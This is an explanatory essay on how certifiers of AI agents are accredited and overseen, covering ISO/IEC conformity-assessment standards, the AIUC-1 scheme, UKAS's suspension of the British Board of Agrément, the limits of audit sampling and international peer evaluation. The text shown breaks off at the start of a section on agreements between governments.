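# Who Certifies the Certifiers of AI Agents: Accreditation, Mutual Recognition and Legal Appointment

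## Certifiers, accreditors and what a certificate claims

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as using software tools, with limited human direction. Vendors of agents now show customers certificates from outside firms, as makers of food, medical devices and electrical goods have long done. Such checking is called conformity assessment. ISO/IEC 17000, the field's vocabulary standard, defines it as showing that something, which can be a product, process, organisation or person, meets stated requirements (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2020). A certifier does the checking and issues the certificate. An accreditation body may check the certifier, and other accreditation bodies may check that body. The whole arrangement may or may not have government backing.

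An accounting firm may want to let software agents work on its clients' records. Fieldguide (2026), a vendor in that market, announced in May 2026 that its agents had been certified to AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. The accounting firm can read the certificate but not the vendor's code or logs. A month's trial would show how the agents handle ordinary work, but little about how they respond to a hostile instruction in a client's spreadsheet. Sensiba, which audits AI agents, has a commercial interest in saying that they are hard to assess, but it is right that they behave differently on every run, hold credentials and act on input from untrusted sources.

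More disclosure by vendors would help only to a degree. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that many safety-relevant details at the companies building the most capable models are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It also argues that outsiders have good reason to distrust a company's assessment of itself. A buyer of agents is in much the same position as these outsiders. The usual solution is for an outside expert to examine the confidential material under contract and publish a conclusion. The buyer then has to judge the expert instead of the agent.

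### Who does the checking

ISO calls a check first-party when a vendor examines its own agent or hires a consultant who works under the vendor's control. The vendor's resulting statement is a declaration. A check by a customer is second-party, as when a bank runs its own attack tests on an agent before signing a contract. ISO puts checks by regulators and consumer groups acting for users in the same class. A third-party check comes from an organisation that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the agent as a user. Only a third party can issue what ISO calls a certification.

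Independence here means freedom from another organisation's control, so a certifier whose whole income comes from the companies it certifies still counts as a third party. Impartiality is a separate requirement. ISO defines it as objectivity about the outcome, and other standards contain rules meant to secure it. These rules appear in *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from the Indian accreditation body NABCB. Certifiers of management systems may not sell management-system consultancy at all. Those that certify AI management systems also may not advise their certification clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management.

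The word "audit" does not specify which kind of check took place, because ISO's definition includes a company's internal audits. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of AI systems, found that most of the audits it covered had no external, independent auditor. Fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so the figures are better evidence about a young research literature than about the firms now selling certificates.

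### The chain, from the standard to the state

Certification starts with a document that sets requirements, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems, meaning the policies and procedures by which an organisation governs its AI. The publisher of such a document does not vouch for the companies that use it. ISO issues no certificates and does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification, so the common phrase "ISO-certified" is wrong about who issued the certificate. The requirements also limit how much a certificate can mean. They may be detailed or general, and a certifier can honestly confirm that a company meets a very undemanding one.

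Someone then has to decide what to check against the text and how to check it. ISO/IEC 17000 calls that set of rules a scheme, and the organisation responsible for it the scheme owner. A government authority, a trade association or a certifier can own a scheme. The owner of AIUC-1 is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents. Owning a scheme does not in itself make an organisation responsible for any particular application of the rules.

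The certifier applies the rules to one client. It vouches that, on the evidence it examined, the client met the requirements within the certificate's scope. The scope specifies the exact standard and the products, activities or sites that the certificate covers. According to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, the certifier alone is responsible for the certificate, not the publisher of the standard. ISO/IEC 17000 notes that the certifier's assurance does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee, so a buyer who wants one has to get it into a contract. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a few safeguards for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells AI assessments, and has a commercial interest in stricter rules for assessors, though this warning would apply to Schellman's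 own reports too.

An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or ANAB in the United States, examines the certifier rather than the certifier's clients. Its accreditation is a formal finding that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. A firm that ANAB has accredited to certify information security is not accredited to certify AI management systems until ANAB assesses it for those as well. ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, and Sensiba received one in May 2025.

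Accreditation is voluntary in most countries, as IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) explains, so many certifiers could lawfully operate without it. ISO cautions that an unaccredited certifier is not necessarily disreputable, but without accreditation the buyer has no outside confirmation of the certifier's competence.

Accreditation bodies also recognise one another, so a buyer in Canada may accept a certificate issued under an Indian accreditation. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) operates the worldwide arrangement. On 1 January 2026 it replaced two older organisations, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. Signatories treat each other's assessments as equivalent, according to Global ACI's *World Accreditation Day 2026* (2026). *The accreditation network*, from the Swiss government's SECO, describes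 three tiers, with national bodies at the base, regional groups in the middle and Global ACI at the top. Teams of experts evaluate the national bodies within each region, and Global ACI runs evaluations between the regional groups. This recognition covers only the equivalence of accreditation bodies and adds no finding about an individual certifier or an AI agent.

A government can act at almost any point in this chain. It can write a standard into law, require a certificate before a product goes on sale, give an accreditation body its authority, or appoint certifiers itself, as EU member states do with notified bodies. Each of these acts gives legal effect to someone's finding, but none is the government's own opinion of a particular product.

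For ISO/IEC 42001, the whole chain exists. Schellman (2026) certifies companies to the standard under an ANAB accreditation, and ANAB belongs to the Global ACI arrangement. ANAB's *International Recognition* explains that members must show through peer assessment that they meet the international rules for accreditation bodies. Everyone above Schellman in that chain is assessing an assessor. Their job is to notice a certifier that habitually overlooks faults, and the chain is not designed for them to find an individual fault that Schellman missed.

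### A certified organisation or a certified product

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is a management-system certificate, a finding that an organisation follows required procedures. A product certificate is a finding that a particular product, or type of product, meets requirements. People have long confused the two, including in the food industry. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000* explains that certification to this food-safety management standard does not mean that the company will never have to recall a product, that anyone has certified the food, or that the certifier has verified full compliance with the law.

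The rules for certifiers are meant to prevent people from mistaking management-system certification for product certification. A company may not put a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any way that a reader could take as a sign of product conformity. ISO/IEC 42006, a supplementary standard for certifiers of AI management systems, adds that every certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services (ISO, 2025). The certificate must also identify the version of the client's "statement of applicability", the document that defines what the certification covers, so a buyer needs to read that document as well to see the full scope.

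Under another clause in NABCB's checklist, the certifier asks the client before the audit which confidential material, such as source code or raw data, it will withhold. The certifier then decides whether it can audit adequately without that material, and must call off the audit if it cannot. A certificate can therefore be valid even if the audit team never saw the code. This is defensible when the certificate covers a set of procedures, but it would be much harder to defend if the certificate covered the agent.

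So the accounting firm needs to know which kind of certificate it has. ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, as Sensiba, which sells certification to that standard, acknowledges. AIUC-1 does concern the agent, so it is closer to what the buyer wants to know. But an AIUC-1 certificate also goes out of date faster, because vendors change their models and the surrounding software more often than procedures change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

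ISO and its sister organisation IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, publish separate rules for each kind of assessor.

| Standard | Whom it governs | What a favourable finding concerns |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | An organisation's procedures |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A particular product, process or service, or a type of it |
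| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | The result of a particular test or measurement |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | An item that an inspector has examined, sometimes using professional judgement |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifiers of persons | One individual's competence |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | The competence and impartiality of any assessor listed above |

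A certificate for an agent would ordinarily fall under ISO/IEC 17065, the product standard, and one for the company that makes it under ISO/IEC 17021-1. The product standard still dates from 2012, but DIN (2026), the German standards institute, took public comments on the final draft of a successor until 28 October 2026. New editions of the standards for inspection and for certifying persons came out in spring 2026, the first since 2012. EA's *Publication of the new international standards* reports that the one on persons now includes requirements on the use of AI in certification.

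### Accredited by whom, and for what

Certification and accreditation are both findings, whereas a licence is permission to practise a trade, such as public accounting. Losing a licence can put a firm out of business. Legal appointment gives an assessor a task under a particular law or public programme. Governments often make accreditation a condition of appointment, which is one reason people confuse the two. For example, the US government's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification requires assessor organisations to meet ISO/IEC 17020, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026).

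"Attestation" has two meanings. In ISO's vocabulary, it is any statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that requirements are met, so declarations, certifications and accreditations are all attestations. American accountants use the word for a signed professional opinion on a client's own account of itself. A SOC 2 report, which covers a service company's controls over matters such as security, is an attestation in the second sense. Readers should therefore read the whole opinion, including any exceptions, and it is inaccurate to call a vendor "SOC 2 certified".

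One firm can hold many of these statuses at once. Schellman describes itself as an accounting firm, a licensed assessor for the payment-card industry, an ISO certification body and an approved assessor for FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. Each status comes from a different authority and covers different work, and holding one does not give a firm any of the others.

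The word "accredited" blurs this most. In February 2026, the headline of a Schellman announcement called the firm the first "accredited" auditor for AIUC-1. The text beneath used "authorized" and added that Schellman was also the first ANAB-accredited certification body for ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB is an outside accreditation body that works to an international standard. For AIUC-1, Zeltser observes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC itself accredits the auditors for its own framework. Sensiba advertises "provisional accreditation" for AIUC-1 while a "witness audit" is under way, using two terms familiar from the older system to refer to AIUC's programme.

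AIUC's use of the word only partly fits ISO's definitions. ISO allows an accreditation body to draw its authority from government, contracts, market acceptance or scheme owners, but it also defines accreditation as a third-party finding. Schellman says that it collects evidence and writes reports, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC therefore uses the work of the auditors it approves, so under ISO's definitions its approval looks more like a second-party check, the kind a manufacturer makes before taking on a supplier. Fieldguide's announcement described the certification as "conducted by Schellman", and a customer could read it without realising that AIUC was the certifier.

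Others use "accreditation" even more loosely. Brundage and colleagues propose an "accreditation program" for auditors of frontier AI, with tiered certifications and specialty endorsements, which sounds closer to a professional qualification. Desai writes that Schellman provides "accredited AI assurance", but the phrase does not make clear which of the firm's services are accredited or who accredited them.

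### The regress

The accounting firm turned to a certifier because it could not judge the agent. It cannot judge the certifier either, so it looks for an accreditation body, which it is equally unable to judge. If an assessor deserves trust only when someone else has checked it, the same is true of the body that checks it, so adding a checker only moves the doubt from one body to the next.

Such a series can go on forever, which no institution could sustain. It can loop back, as when accreditation bodies evaluate one another, but then a doubt about the whole group remains. Or it can stop at a body that nobody checks. The rules already block the shortest loop, since a clause in NABCB's checklist forbids a certifier of management systems from certifying another certifier's work of that kind, but the question of who checks the checker then applies to the body above them.

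AI auditing faces the same difficulty. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work at AIUC, want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its legitimacy would come from the government's final approval of its standards. The government need not know more about AI agents than the auditors do, because its approval adds legal authority rather than another finding of competence. Something other than a finding of competence has to end the chain of checkers, since any further checker would itself need checking.

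## How an accreditation body assesses a certifier

Accreditation bodies work to ISO/IEC 17011. Its current edition, *Conformity assessment* (2017), covers the whole relationship with a certifier, from application to possible withdrawal of accreditation, but lets each accreditation body decide details such as how many audits to watch. UKAS and ANAB therefore run somewhat different versions of the same procedure. In both, assessors examine a sample of the certifier's work and infer how the certifier behaves the rest of the time.

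### Application and document review

A certifier applies for a particular scope, naming the type of certification, the schemes and standards and, where relevant, the industry sectors. It describes its legal status, staff and locations. Applicants to UKAS also send their key policies and procedures, according to UKAS's *Certification body accreditation*. Applicants to ANAB must pay a fee and show that they meet the basic requirements of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, before they can buy the application for a specific standard. ISO/IEC 42001 has its own application, and ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the requirements.

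The accreditation body must first review whether it has the competence and staff to do the assessment. This can be an obstacle in a new field. UKAS's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 252 lead assessors, 560 technical assessors and 356 technical experts, but still describes difficulty finding and keeping technical people in some areas. A technical expert provides subject knowledge but may not assess alone, so an accreditation body can bring in an AI specialist who has never assessed a certifier.

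The accreditation body then appoints a team and tells the certifier who is on it. The certifier may object to a member if it gives reasons. The team reads the certifier's documents, and the process can end there if the documents are poor enough. If the certifier lies or conceals information, the accreditation body must reject the application. ANAB also sells an optional preliminary visit "for guidance". This comes close to consultancy, and ISO requires accreditation bodies to take care that such visits do not become that.

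### What the assessors examine

Much of the assessment at the certifier's office concerns its auditors. Assessors check whether an auditor's training and experience match the sectors that person audits. They also interview staff and sample files from finished audits. A file should show who did the audit, how long it took, what evidence the auditor saw and how the client corrected any faults. Assessors would ask the certifier to explain a two-day audit of a large company, or the same paragraph in five clients' reports.

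Assessors also look for conflicts of interest. The ban on selling consultancy applies to the firm, so people can get round it by moving between firms. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore also restricts individuals. As a rule, someone who has advised a client may not take part in its certification for at least two years. A certifier that has carried out a client's internal audits should also wait two years before certifying the system it audited. Certifiers also may not present their certification as linked to a particular consultancy, or suggest that hiring one would make the certificate easier to get.

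Risks from ownership and money are harder to police, because every certifier has owners and needs income. The certifier must identify the risks from its owners, finances and sales commissions, show how it controls them, and review its sources of income. An assessor might ask what share of revenue comes from the largest client, or whether managers earn bonuses for keeping clients. The standard does not limit how much a certifier can depend on one client, so the assessor has to judge whether the certifier's controls are good enough.

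The person who decides on a certificate must not have carried out the audit. Assessors can check this in the certifier's files by comparing names and looking for cases in which the decision-maker sent a report back. If no decision-maker has questioned an auditor in several years, the auditors may be excellent, or the decision-makers may be signing reports without reading them.

### Witnessed audits

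In part of the assessment, called witnessing, the accreditation body sends people to watch the certifier's auditors audit a client. Where applicable, certifiers' contracts must require clients to let these observers in. An accreditation body must justify leaving witnessing out of its plan. IAF's *Witnessing Activities for the Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies* (2019) adds mandatory rules for witnessing management-system certifiers.

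*The Accreditation Process* (2025) describes how the Philippine accreditation body PAB assesses a new applicant. The office assessment comes first, and the witnessed audits must follow within six months. PAB's assessors recommend only the parts of the scope that they have witnessed in that time. The applicant must ensure that it has clients whose audits PAB can witness. A certifier entering a new field therefore needs clients before it has the accreditation that would help it win them, and its first clients take a risk by hiring a certifier not yet accredited for that work.

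At the end of the assessment, the team meets the certifier, explains its findings and reports in writing any nonconformities, meaning failures to meet a requirement. The certifier must analyse the extent and cause of each one, then correct it by a deadline. The team may point out areas for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions, because on the next visit it would be assessing its own advice.

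### Who decides

The same separation applies to the accreditation body. Its assessors can recommend an outcome, but competent people who took no part in the assessment must decide. Assessors who have spent days with a certifier may come to share its view of a problem, and someone who wasn't involved may notice that the evidence does not support their recommendation.

An accreditation body's final decision can differ from its assessors' recommendation, as a dispute in Britain shows. The British Board of Agrément (BBA) certifies construction products. BBA (2026) recounts that in July 2025 the organisation moved its business from a company limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders, to a company limited by shares, so that it could take outside investment. The old company still held the accreditation. UKAS's assessors reviewed the new company in September and recommended transferring the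 accreditation to it, subject to independent review. UKAS refused the transfer in December. In February 2026 the same team made an unannounced visit to examine the corporate structure, and on the 26th UKAS suspended all of BBA's accreditations.

BBA, an interested party, maintains that nothing in its structure changed between the favourable recommendation and the suspension. *United Kingdom Accreditation Service statement on BBA suspension* (2026) says that UKAS's contracts forbid it to disclose the reasons to the public, though it can inform regulators, and that it does not suspend anyone over minor administrative points. The decision-makers may have caught something the assessors missed, or they may have been too strict about a change of legal form. A builder who relies on BBA certificates cannot tell which, although the answer matters a great deal in deciding whether to trust BBA's past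 work.

### Surveillance, extensions and sanctions

An accreditation cycle can last up to five years. The accreditation body must assess a sample of the certifier's scope at least every two years, and normally visits on site at least that often. It fully reassesses the certifier before the cycle ends. ANAB exceeds the minimum by conducting office and witness assessments every year. A complaint or a change of ownership can prompt an extra visit.

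Certifiers can also add to their scope between reassessments. The accreditation body decides how to assess each addition based on the risk, and may witness an audit or use a lighter method. UKAS granted 134 new accreditations and 1,151 extensions of scope in 2024-25, so new work enters the system much more often through bodies that UKAS has already accredited. A firm that already certifies information security would extend its scope to cover AI management systems.

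If a certifier no longer meets the requirements, the accreditation body can suspend its accreditation, reduce its scope or withdraw it. The body must start withdrawal if there is evidence of fraud. UKAS's *Suspending, withdrawing or reducing accreditation* distinguishes suspensions that UKAS imposes for failures from those it imposes for unpaid fees and those that a certifier requests, for example because a key employee has left. UKAS expects most suspended bodies to recover within three months, or nine in exceptional cases. CSWIP's *UKAS accreditation reinstated* reports that a certifier of individuals regained its accreditation after completing the required actions.

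Suspension has a limited effect on certificates already issued. BBA could not issue new ones under UKAS accreditation, but its existing accredited certificates remained valid until they expired. It could also go on selling certification, provided it did not imply that UKAS accreditation covered the new work. Keeping existing certificates valid avoids punishing manufacturers who did nothing wrong, but it leaves a buyer holding an accredited certificate from a certifier that UKAS no longer regards as meeting the requirements.

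ISO requires accreditation bodies to publish suspensions and withdrawals, with dates and scopes. UKAS's *Organisations under sanction*, updated on 26 October 2026, lists 19 accreditations withdrawn in the previous twelve months. UKAS has granted nearly 3,000, so the yearly rate is about 0.6%. Ten of the 19 belonged to testing laboratories, five to inspection bodies, only one to a management system certifier and none to a product certifier. Management system certifiers held 115 accreditations according to the 2025 report.

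The same list has 25 entries for imposed suspensions. UKAS had since withdrawn three of those accreditations, and the rest belonged to 15 organisations, two of which, BBA and APHC Certification, were certifiers. UKAS had said that BBA's suspension could last until 25 November 2026 at the latest. However, the nine-month limit is evidently not absolute, because a hospital trust's suspension on the list was already eleven months old.

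These low numbers could mean that nearly all certifiers behave well or that UKAS seldom finds out about those that do not. In the same twelve months, at least six accreditations of management-system certifiers ended by resignation, compared with the one withdrawal. A resignation is not evidence of misconduct, since companies merge, restructure and leave markets, but a certifier that expected to lose its accreditation could also resign first and so not be counted as a withdrawal. The list of withdrawals goes back only twelve months, so a buyer cannot use it to find older ones.

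### Complaints and appeals

Anyone may complain to an accreditation body about a certifier. Where appropriate, the certifier gets the first chance to resolve the complaint. If it returns to the accreditation body, that body must gather the evidence itself, keep the complainant informed and have someone who was not involved make or approve the decision. UKAS received 70 complaints in 2024-25 about the more than 2,500 bodies it accredits, fewer than three per hundred.

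A certifier can appeal against a decision by asking for it to be reconsidered. The accreditation body runs this process too. ISO requires that people who were not involved in the disputed decision make or approve the ruling, but it also forbids any other organisation to have the power to approve accreditation decisions. This ban protects an accreditation body from a minister or trade association that wants a favoured certifier approved, but it also means that the standard provides no outside tribunal for a certifier that distrusts the whole body. BBA's first appeal, against the refused transfer, failed within a month. BBA then appealed again, and separately appealed against the suspension. UKAS asked BBA to approve the members of the review panel but declined its request for a meeting, which UKAS considered inappropriate.

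### How much sampling can catch

An accreditation body that witnesses only a few of a certifier's audits can miss negligent ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a certifier's audits are negligent and that the accreditation body witnesses six audits a year, chosen at random. The chance that all six are sound is 0.95^6, or about 74%, so the accreditation body sees no negligent audits in roughly three years out of four.

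Over a five-year cycle the assessors would watch 30 audits, and their chance of seeing at least one bad audit would rise to 79%. To reach 95% they would have to watch 59, which would take nearly ten years. Even then, a single bad audit would look like an isolated lapse, and the certifier would correct it, retrain the auditor and keep its accreditation.

Six a year is not unreasonably low. UKAS delivered 36,787 assessment days in 2024-25, of which 3,070 were for witnessed assessments. The certifiers and inspection bodies in its report held 696 accreditations, so even if UKAS had spent all 3,070 of those days on them, each accreditation would have received an average of between four and five days. Large certifiers will get more than the average, but they also carry out far more audits.

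The 26% also assumes that auditors behave the same way when watched, but they usually know in advance that an assessor is coming. The accreditation body agrees the dates and plan with the certifier, which arranges the visit and may be able to send its best people and allow them more time. An auditor who normally skips the warehouse will inspect it with an assessor present. If half of the audits that would have been negligent are done carefully for the day, the share of witnessed audits that are negligent falls to 2.5%, and the chance of seeing one in a year falls to 14%. Witnessing tests ability much better than it tests everyday diligence, because an auditor who does not understand the client's technology cannot learn it for the visit.

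File review fills part of that gap, because the certifier did the work before it knew which files the assessors would choose. Reading a file is also cheaper than travelling to an audit, so assessors can cover more of them. But a careless auditor can still write a tidy report. Suppose that only a quarter of negligent audits leave a visible trace in the file and that the assessors read 40 files a year.

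| What the accreditation body does in a year | Share of audits with visible negligence | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses 6 audits, and auditors behave as usual | 5% | 26% |
| Witnesses 6 audits, and half of the negligent ones improve | 2.5% | 14% |
| Reads 40 files, and a quarter of the negligent ones show it | 1.25% | 40% |
| Witnesses 6 and reads 40, on the two less favourable assumptions | | 48% |

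The figures change with the assumptions, but over a fair range of them a large sample of files can be more useful than a few announced visits, even if most negligence leaves no trace in the files. Unannounced visits, which ISO lists among the permitted techniques, would bring the witnessing figure back towards 26%, but they are awkward to arrange for an audit at a client's premises because the client has to admit the observers.

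Unlike random sampling, complaints direct the assessors to a particular audit, and assessors can learn more from one well-documented complaint than from years of sampling. But a negligent certifier's client has received its certificate with little trouble and has no reason to complain. Competitors, employees and buyers whom the product has let down do have a reason, but most of them never see the audit file. Buyers often learn that something was wrong only after the harm has occurred.

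### One national body or several

European law gives each country a single accreditation body. Under Regulation 765/2008 (consolidated text, European Union 2021), a member state that does not run accreditation itself must entrust it to its national body as a public authority activity. That body must operate as a not-for-profit and may not sell the services that certifiers sell. *The European System of Accreditation*, published by LASA, the Lithuanian accreditation body, adds that national bodies do not compete with one another. Britain has kept this model since leaving the EU, and its government appoints UKAS as the only national accreditation body.

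The United States has no equivalent law. ANAB competes there with other accreditation bodies, such as A2LA and the International Accreditation Service, and a certifier can choose among them.

The main argument for a single national accreditation body is that a certifier it refuses cannot take the same application to a more lenient rival in the same country. UKAS, for example, can turn down a British certifier without worrying that a rival will collect the fees. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) add that binding rules support trade by helping member states trust certificates from one another's certifiers. The regulation covers both voluntary and legally required certification, on the grounds that the quality of a certificate matters equally in both.

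Competition between accreditation bodies protects certifiers against a slow, expensive or mistaken monopoly. Under a system like the American one, BBA could have taken its new company to another accreditation body during its dispute with UKAS. Whether that would have been good for builders depends on whether UKAS was right, because a certifier that deserves its suspension could switch in the same way. Competing bodies also have a reason to open programmes in new fields early. ANAB was already accrediting certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 when UKAS's 2025 report still listed AI management systems among its active development projects, but one comparison is weak evidence for a general rule.

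On balance, a single accreditation body looks safer where the main danger is that certifiers will shop for a lenient one, and certifiers whose clients want a quick certificate have a strong reason to do so. The European monopoly stops at the border, though. UKAS's list of sanctions and resignations includes a certifier in Seoul and a laboratory in Dubai, where other accreditation bodies can compete for the same customers.

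The European arrangement may change. In March, the European Commission (2026) was preparing a proposal to revise the framework of product law to which the regulation belongs, and expected to adopt it in the third quarter of the year. EA (2026), the association of European accreditation bodies, wants the core principles kept and warns that altering them would fragment the system and weaken trust. Its members hold the existing monopolies, so its view is predictable, but there would be a real risk of leniency if several bodies in each country competed for certifiers.

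### Who pays the accreditation body

Under both models, the certifiers pay. ANAB charges for the initial application and again for each standard. UKAS charges by the day for assessment, bills travel time for work abroad and adds an annual fee for some organisations. Its turnover reached £48.1 million in 2024-25, about £1,300 for each assessment day, although turnover also includes annual fees and other income. Its profit margin was 7.2%, which it describes as within its target range, and it uses the profit for investment. A not-for-profit accreditation body can therefore earn a surplus and have an interest in growth.

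ISO asks an accreditation body to describe its sources of income and to publish general information about them, but does not limit how much may come from the organisations it assesses. UKAS surveys those organisations as customers, and in 2024-25 they gave its service a score of 83%. Their complaints were mostly about service levels and seldom about accreditation decisions. Surveying them is a sensible way to check whether UKAS responds promptly, but a certifier that has just received a long list of nonconformities is a poor judge of whether its assessors were too strict.

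A country's sole accreditation body has less to fear from an unhappy customer than one with competitors, because the customer cannot switch to a domestic rival. But it still gains when the market for certification grows. UKAS and the TIC Council, the trade association for testing, inspection and certification companies, lead the AIQI Consortium, which promotes assurance for AI. The consortium has provided a free course on ISO/IEC 42001 to more than 3,500 people. ISO's rules allow general training of this kind, but it makes UKAS a partner of the industry it assesses in promoting a standard that brings both of them work.

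Government oversight is one check on UKAS. The Department for Business and Trade's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) with UKAS provides for the department to monitor its performance as the national body, and also covers fees and appeals. Scrutiny after a disaster is another check. UKAS began a programme of internal reforms, called PACE, after investigating its own part in the events behind the Grenfell Tower fire. In November 2024 it presented those reforms to 11 evaluators from other accreditation bodies, who spent a week assessing whether UKAS met ISO/IEC 17011.

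## How accreditors recognise each other, and where the chain ends

Accreditation bodies are usually checked through peer evaluation by their counterparts in other countries. Eleven of these evaluators spent a week at UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body. UKAS passed, and European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) confirmed it as a signatory of the European recognition agreement from 31 May 2025, for testing, inspection and the main kinds of certification. The next full evaluation is due in November 2028.

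### Peer evaluation

The current worldwide rules are in IAF/ILAC (2025) and become mandatory in March 2027. An accreditation body normally applies for recognition to its regional group of accreditation bodies. It must meet ISO/IEC 17011 and have handled at least one accreditation in each field it wants recognised. A regional group can set stricter requirements. APAC (2026), the Asia-Pacific group's rulebook, requires newcomers to have three years of full operation and at least two accredited organisations in each field.

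A committee of the group appoints a team leader and approves the team. Evaluators work for other member bodies, and each member must supply its fair share of them. Nobody may evaluate a body that has employed them or paid for their advice in the past three years. On a re-evaluation, most of the team must be new. The body under evaluation pays for travel and hotels, but in the Asia-Pacific group it does not pay for the evaluators' time. Under the rules, evaluators fly economy on journeys of up to seven hours' flying and premium economy on longer ones.

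Since nobody earns a fee, evaluators have little financial reason to be lenient. Reciprocity is a bigger concern, because an evaluator's own employer will be evaluated within four years, perhaps by someone from the body now under evaluation. APAC advises its committee to avoid having two bodies' staff lead evaluations of each other within a short time. That prevents the most obvious exchange of favours, but every member still has an interest in evaluations being lenient overall.

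The visit usually lasts about a week. Evaluators receive the body's documents and self-assessment three months ahead. They interview staff at its offices, sample files and check whether the body sent assessors who understood the work. They also watch the body's assessors carry out assessments, normally at least one for each main standard. If the risk looks low, they can leave up to half of those standards until the next evaluation.

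For certification, IAF/ILAC tell evaluators to watch only the assessment at the certifier's office. Evaluators judging UKAS's work therefore see its staff examine a certifier, but ordinarily do not see the certifier audit a company.

The sample is also small. EA (2024) reports that 14 evaluations in 2023 took 940 person-days, or about 67 each. At its 2024-25 rate, UKAS delivers about 147,000 days of assessment over a four-year cycle, so an average evaluation would provide about one day of checking for every 2,200 days of UKAS's work. This is enough to find out whether an accreditation body has competent staff and follows its procedures, but it is very unlikely to reveal one assessor who has become too friendly with one certifier.

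After the visit, the body must explain and correct any nonconformities. People who were not on the team review the report, and then the group decides. In Europe, every signatory has a vote. In the Asia-Pacific group, team members may not cast their employers' votes, and the body under evaluation must abstain. The group's council may not admit or keep a member until the evaluators and reviewers accept that every nonconformity is closed. If the reviewers expect that a report will not produce a clear consensus, they ask the team leader to revise it before the vote. This presumably prevents some disagreements in the council, including a few that might have been useful.

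A group can suspend a member or withdraw its recognition. Under the worldwide rules, a suspension can last up to six months. A suspended body may have to stop describing itself as a signatory, stop putting the recognition mark on its documents and tell its certifiers about the suspension. In the Asia-Pacific group, a body that loses recognition also loses its membership and normally has to wait two years to reapply. It can appeal, and it keeps its status during the appeal unless the group decides otherwise.

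A regional suspension also takes effect worldwide. ILAC's *Signatory Status of NAAU, Ukraine Suspended* reports that Ukraine's accreditation body lost its worldwide recognition for inspection in March 2021 because the European group had suspended it. According to ILAC, Guatemala's body lost its worldwide recognition in March 2023, after it was suspended in the Americas.

Such cases are rare. The European group carried out 75 evaluations from 2019 to 2023 and suspended one member. Evaluators recorded 93 nonconformities in 2023, between six and seven per evaluation, but members generally correct them and stay in. The count of suspensions excludes other exits, such as the end of the Belarusian body's EA membership in May 2023.

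As with UKAS's own sanctions, the low rate could reflect good behaviour or leniency. The evaluation reports might show which, but they are confidential. An evaluated body can ask for permission to show its report to particular outsiders, who must also keep it confidential. A buyer can find out that UKAS remains a signatory but not what the evaluators criticised.

Evaluators are also hard to find. Maria Papatzikou, who chairs the European group's deciding council, writes that the group carried out more evaluations in 2025 in fewer person-days, because the evaluations covered fewer fields. The number of evaluators stayed about the same, and the group is trying to recruit more. Evaluations in new fields such as AI will draw on the same limited pool of people.

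### One worldwide arrangement

Global ACI has two predecessors, ILAC and IAF. ILAC dealt with laboratories and inspection bodies, and IAF dealt mainly with certification. IAF/ILAC's *Update on the Establishment of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2025) traces ILAC to a conference in 1977. IAF dates from 1993. Their members decided in 2019 to merge them, and Global ACI registered as a non-profit society in New Zealand in December 2024.

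Global ACI started with 126 accreditation bodies as full members and a single recognition arrangement, according to EA's *Global ACI Recognition*. The arrangement covers eleven kinds of work, from calibration and product certification to biobanks. Two of the six regional groups are for Africa, and the other four are for Europe, the Americas, the Asia-Pacific and the Arab countries. Evaluators from outside the group check each one every four years. No higher organisation evaluates Global ACI itself.

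IAF and ILAC still exist, chiefly to protect their marks. Global ACI expects to accept those marks until at least 1 January 2029, so an IAF mark on a certificate from 2026 is not a sign of forgery.

Accreditation bodies gain recognition field by field. At the end of 2023, 42 European bodies were signatories for testing but only 35 for management-system certification. In the Asia-Pacific group, a body that already has recognition for a main field can add a sub-field by declaring that it meets the requirements. Evaluators don't fully examine the sub-field until the next evaluation, which may be almost four years away. If the group treats the AI management-system standard this way, a certificate could carry international recognition before any peer has watched an accreditation body assess a certifier for that standard.

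The arrangement binds only its signatories, not governments or buyers, but a government can choose to rely on it. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) offers regulators a model clause requiring certificates from bodies accredited by a signatory for the relevant standard and scope. If a regulator copies this clause into law, the right to sell a product in that country depends partly on a private arrangement.

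### Agreements between governments

Governments can also promise each other to accept assessments made abroad. The European Community and the United States signed such an agreement in May 1998, covering telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility, electrical safety, recreational craft, medical devices and the inspection of medicine factories.

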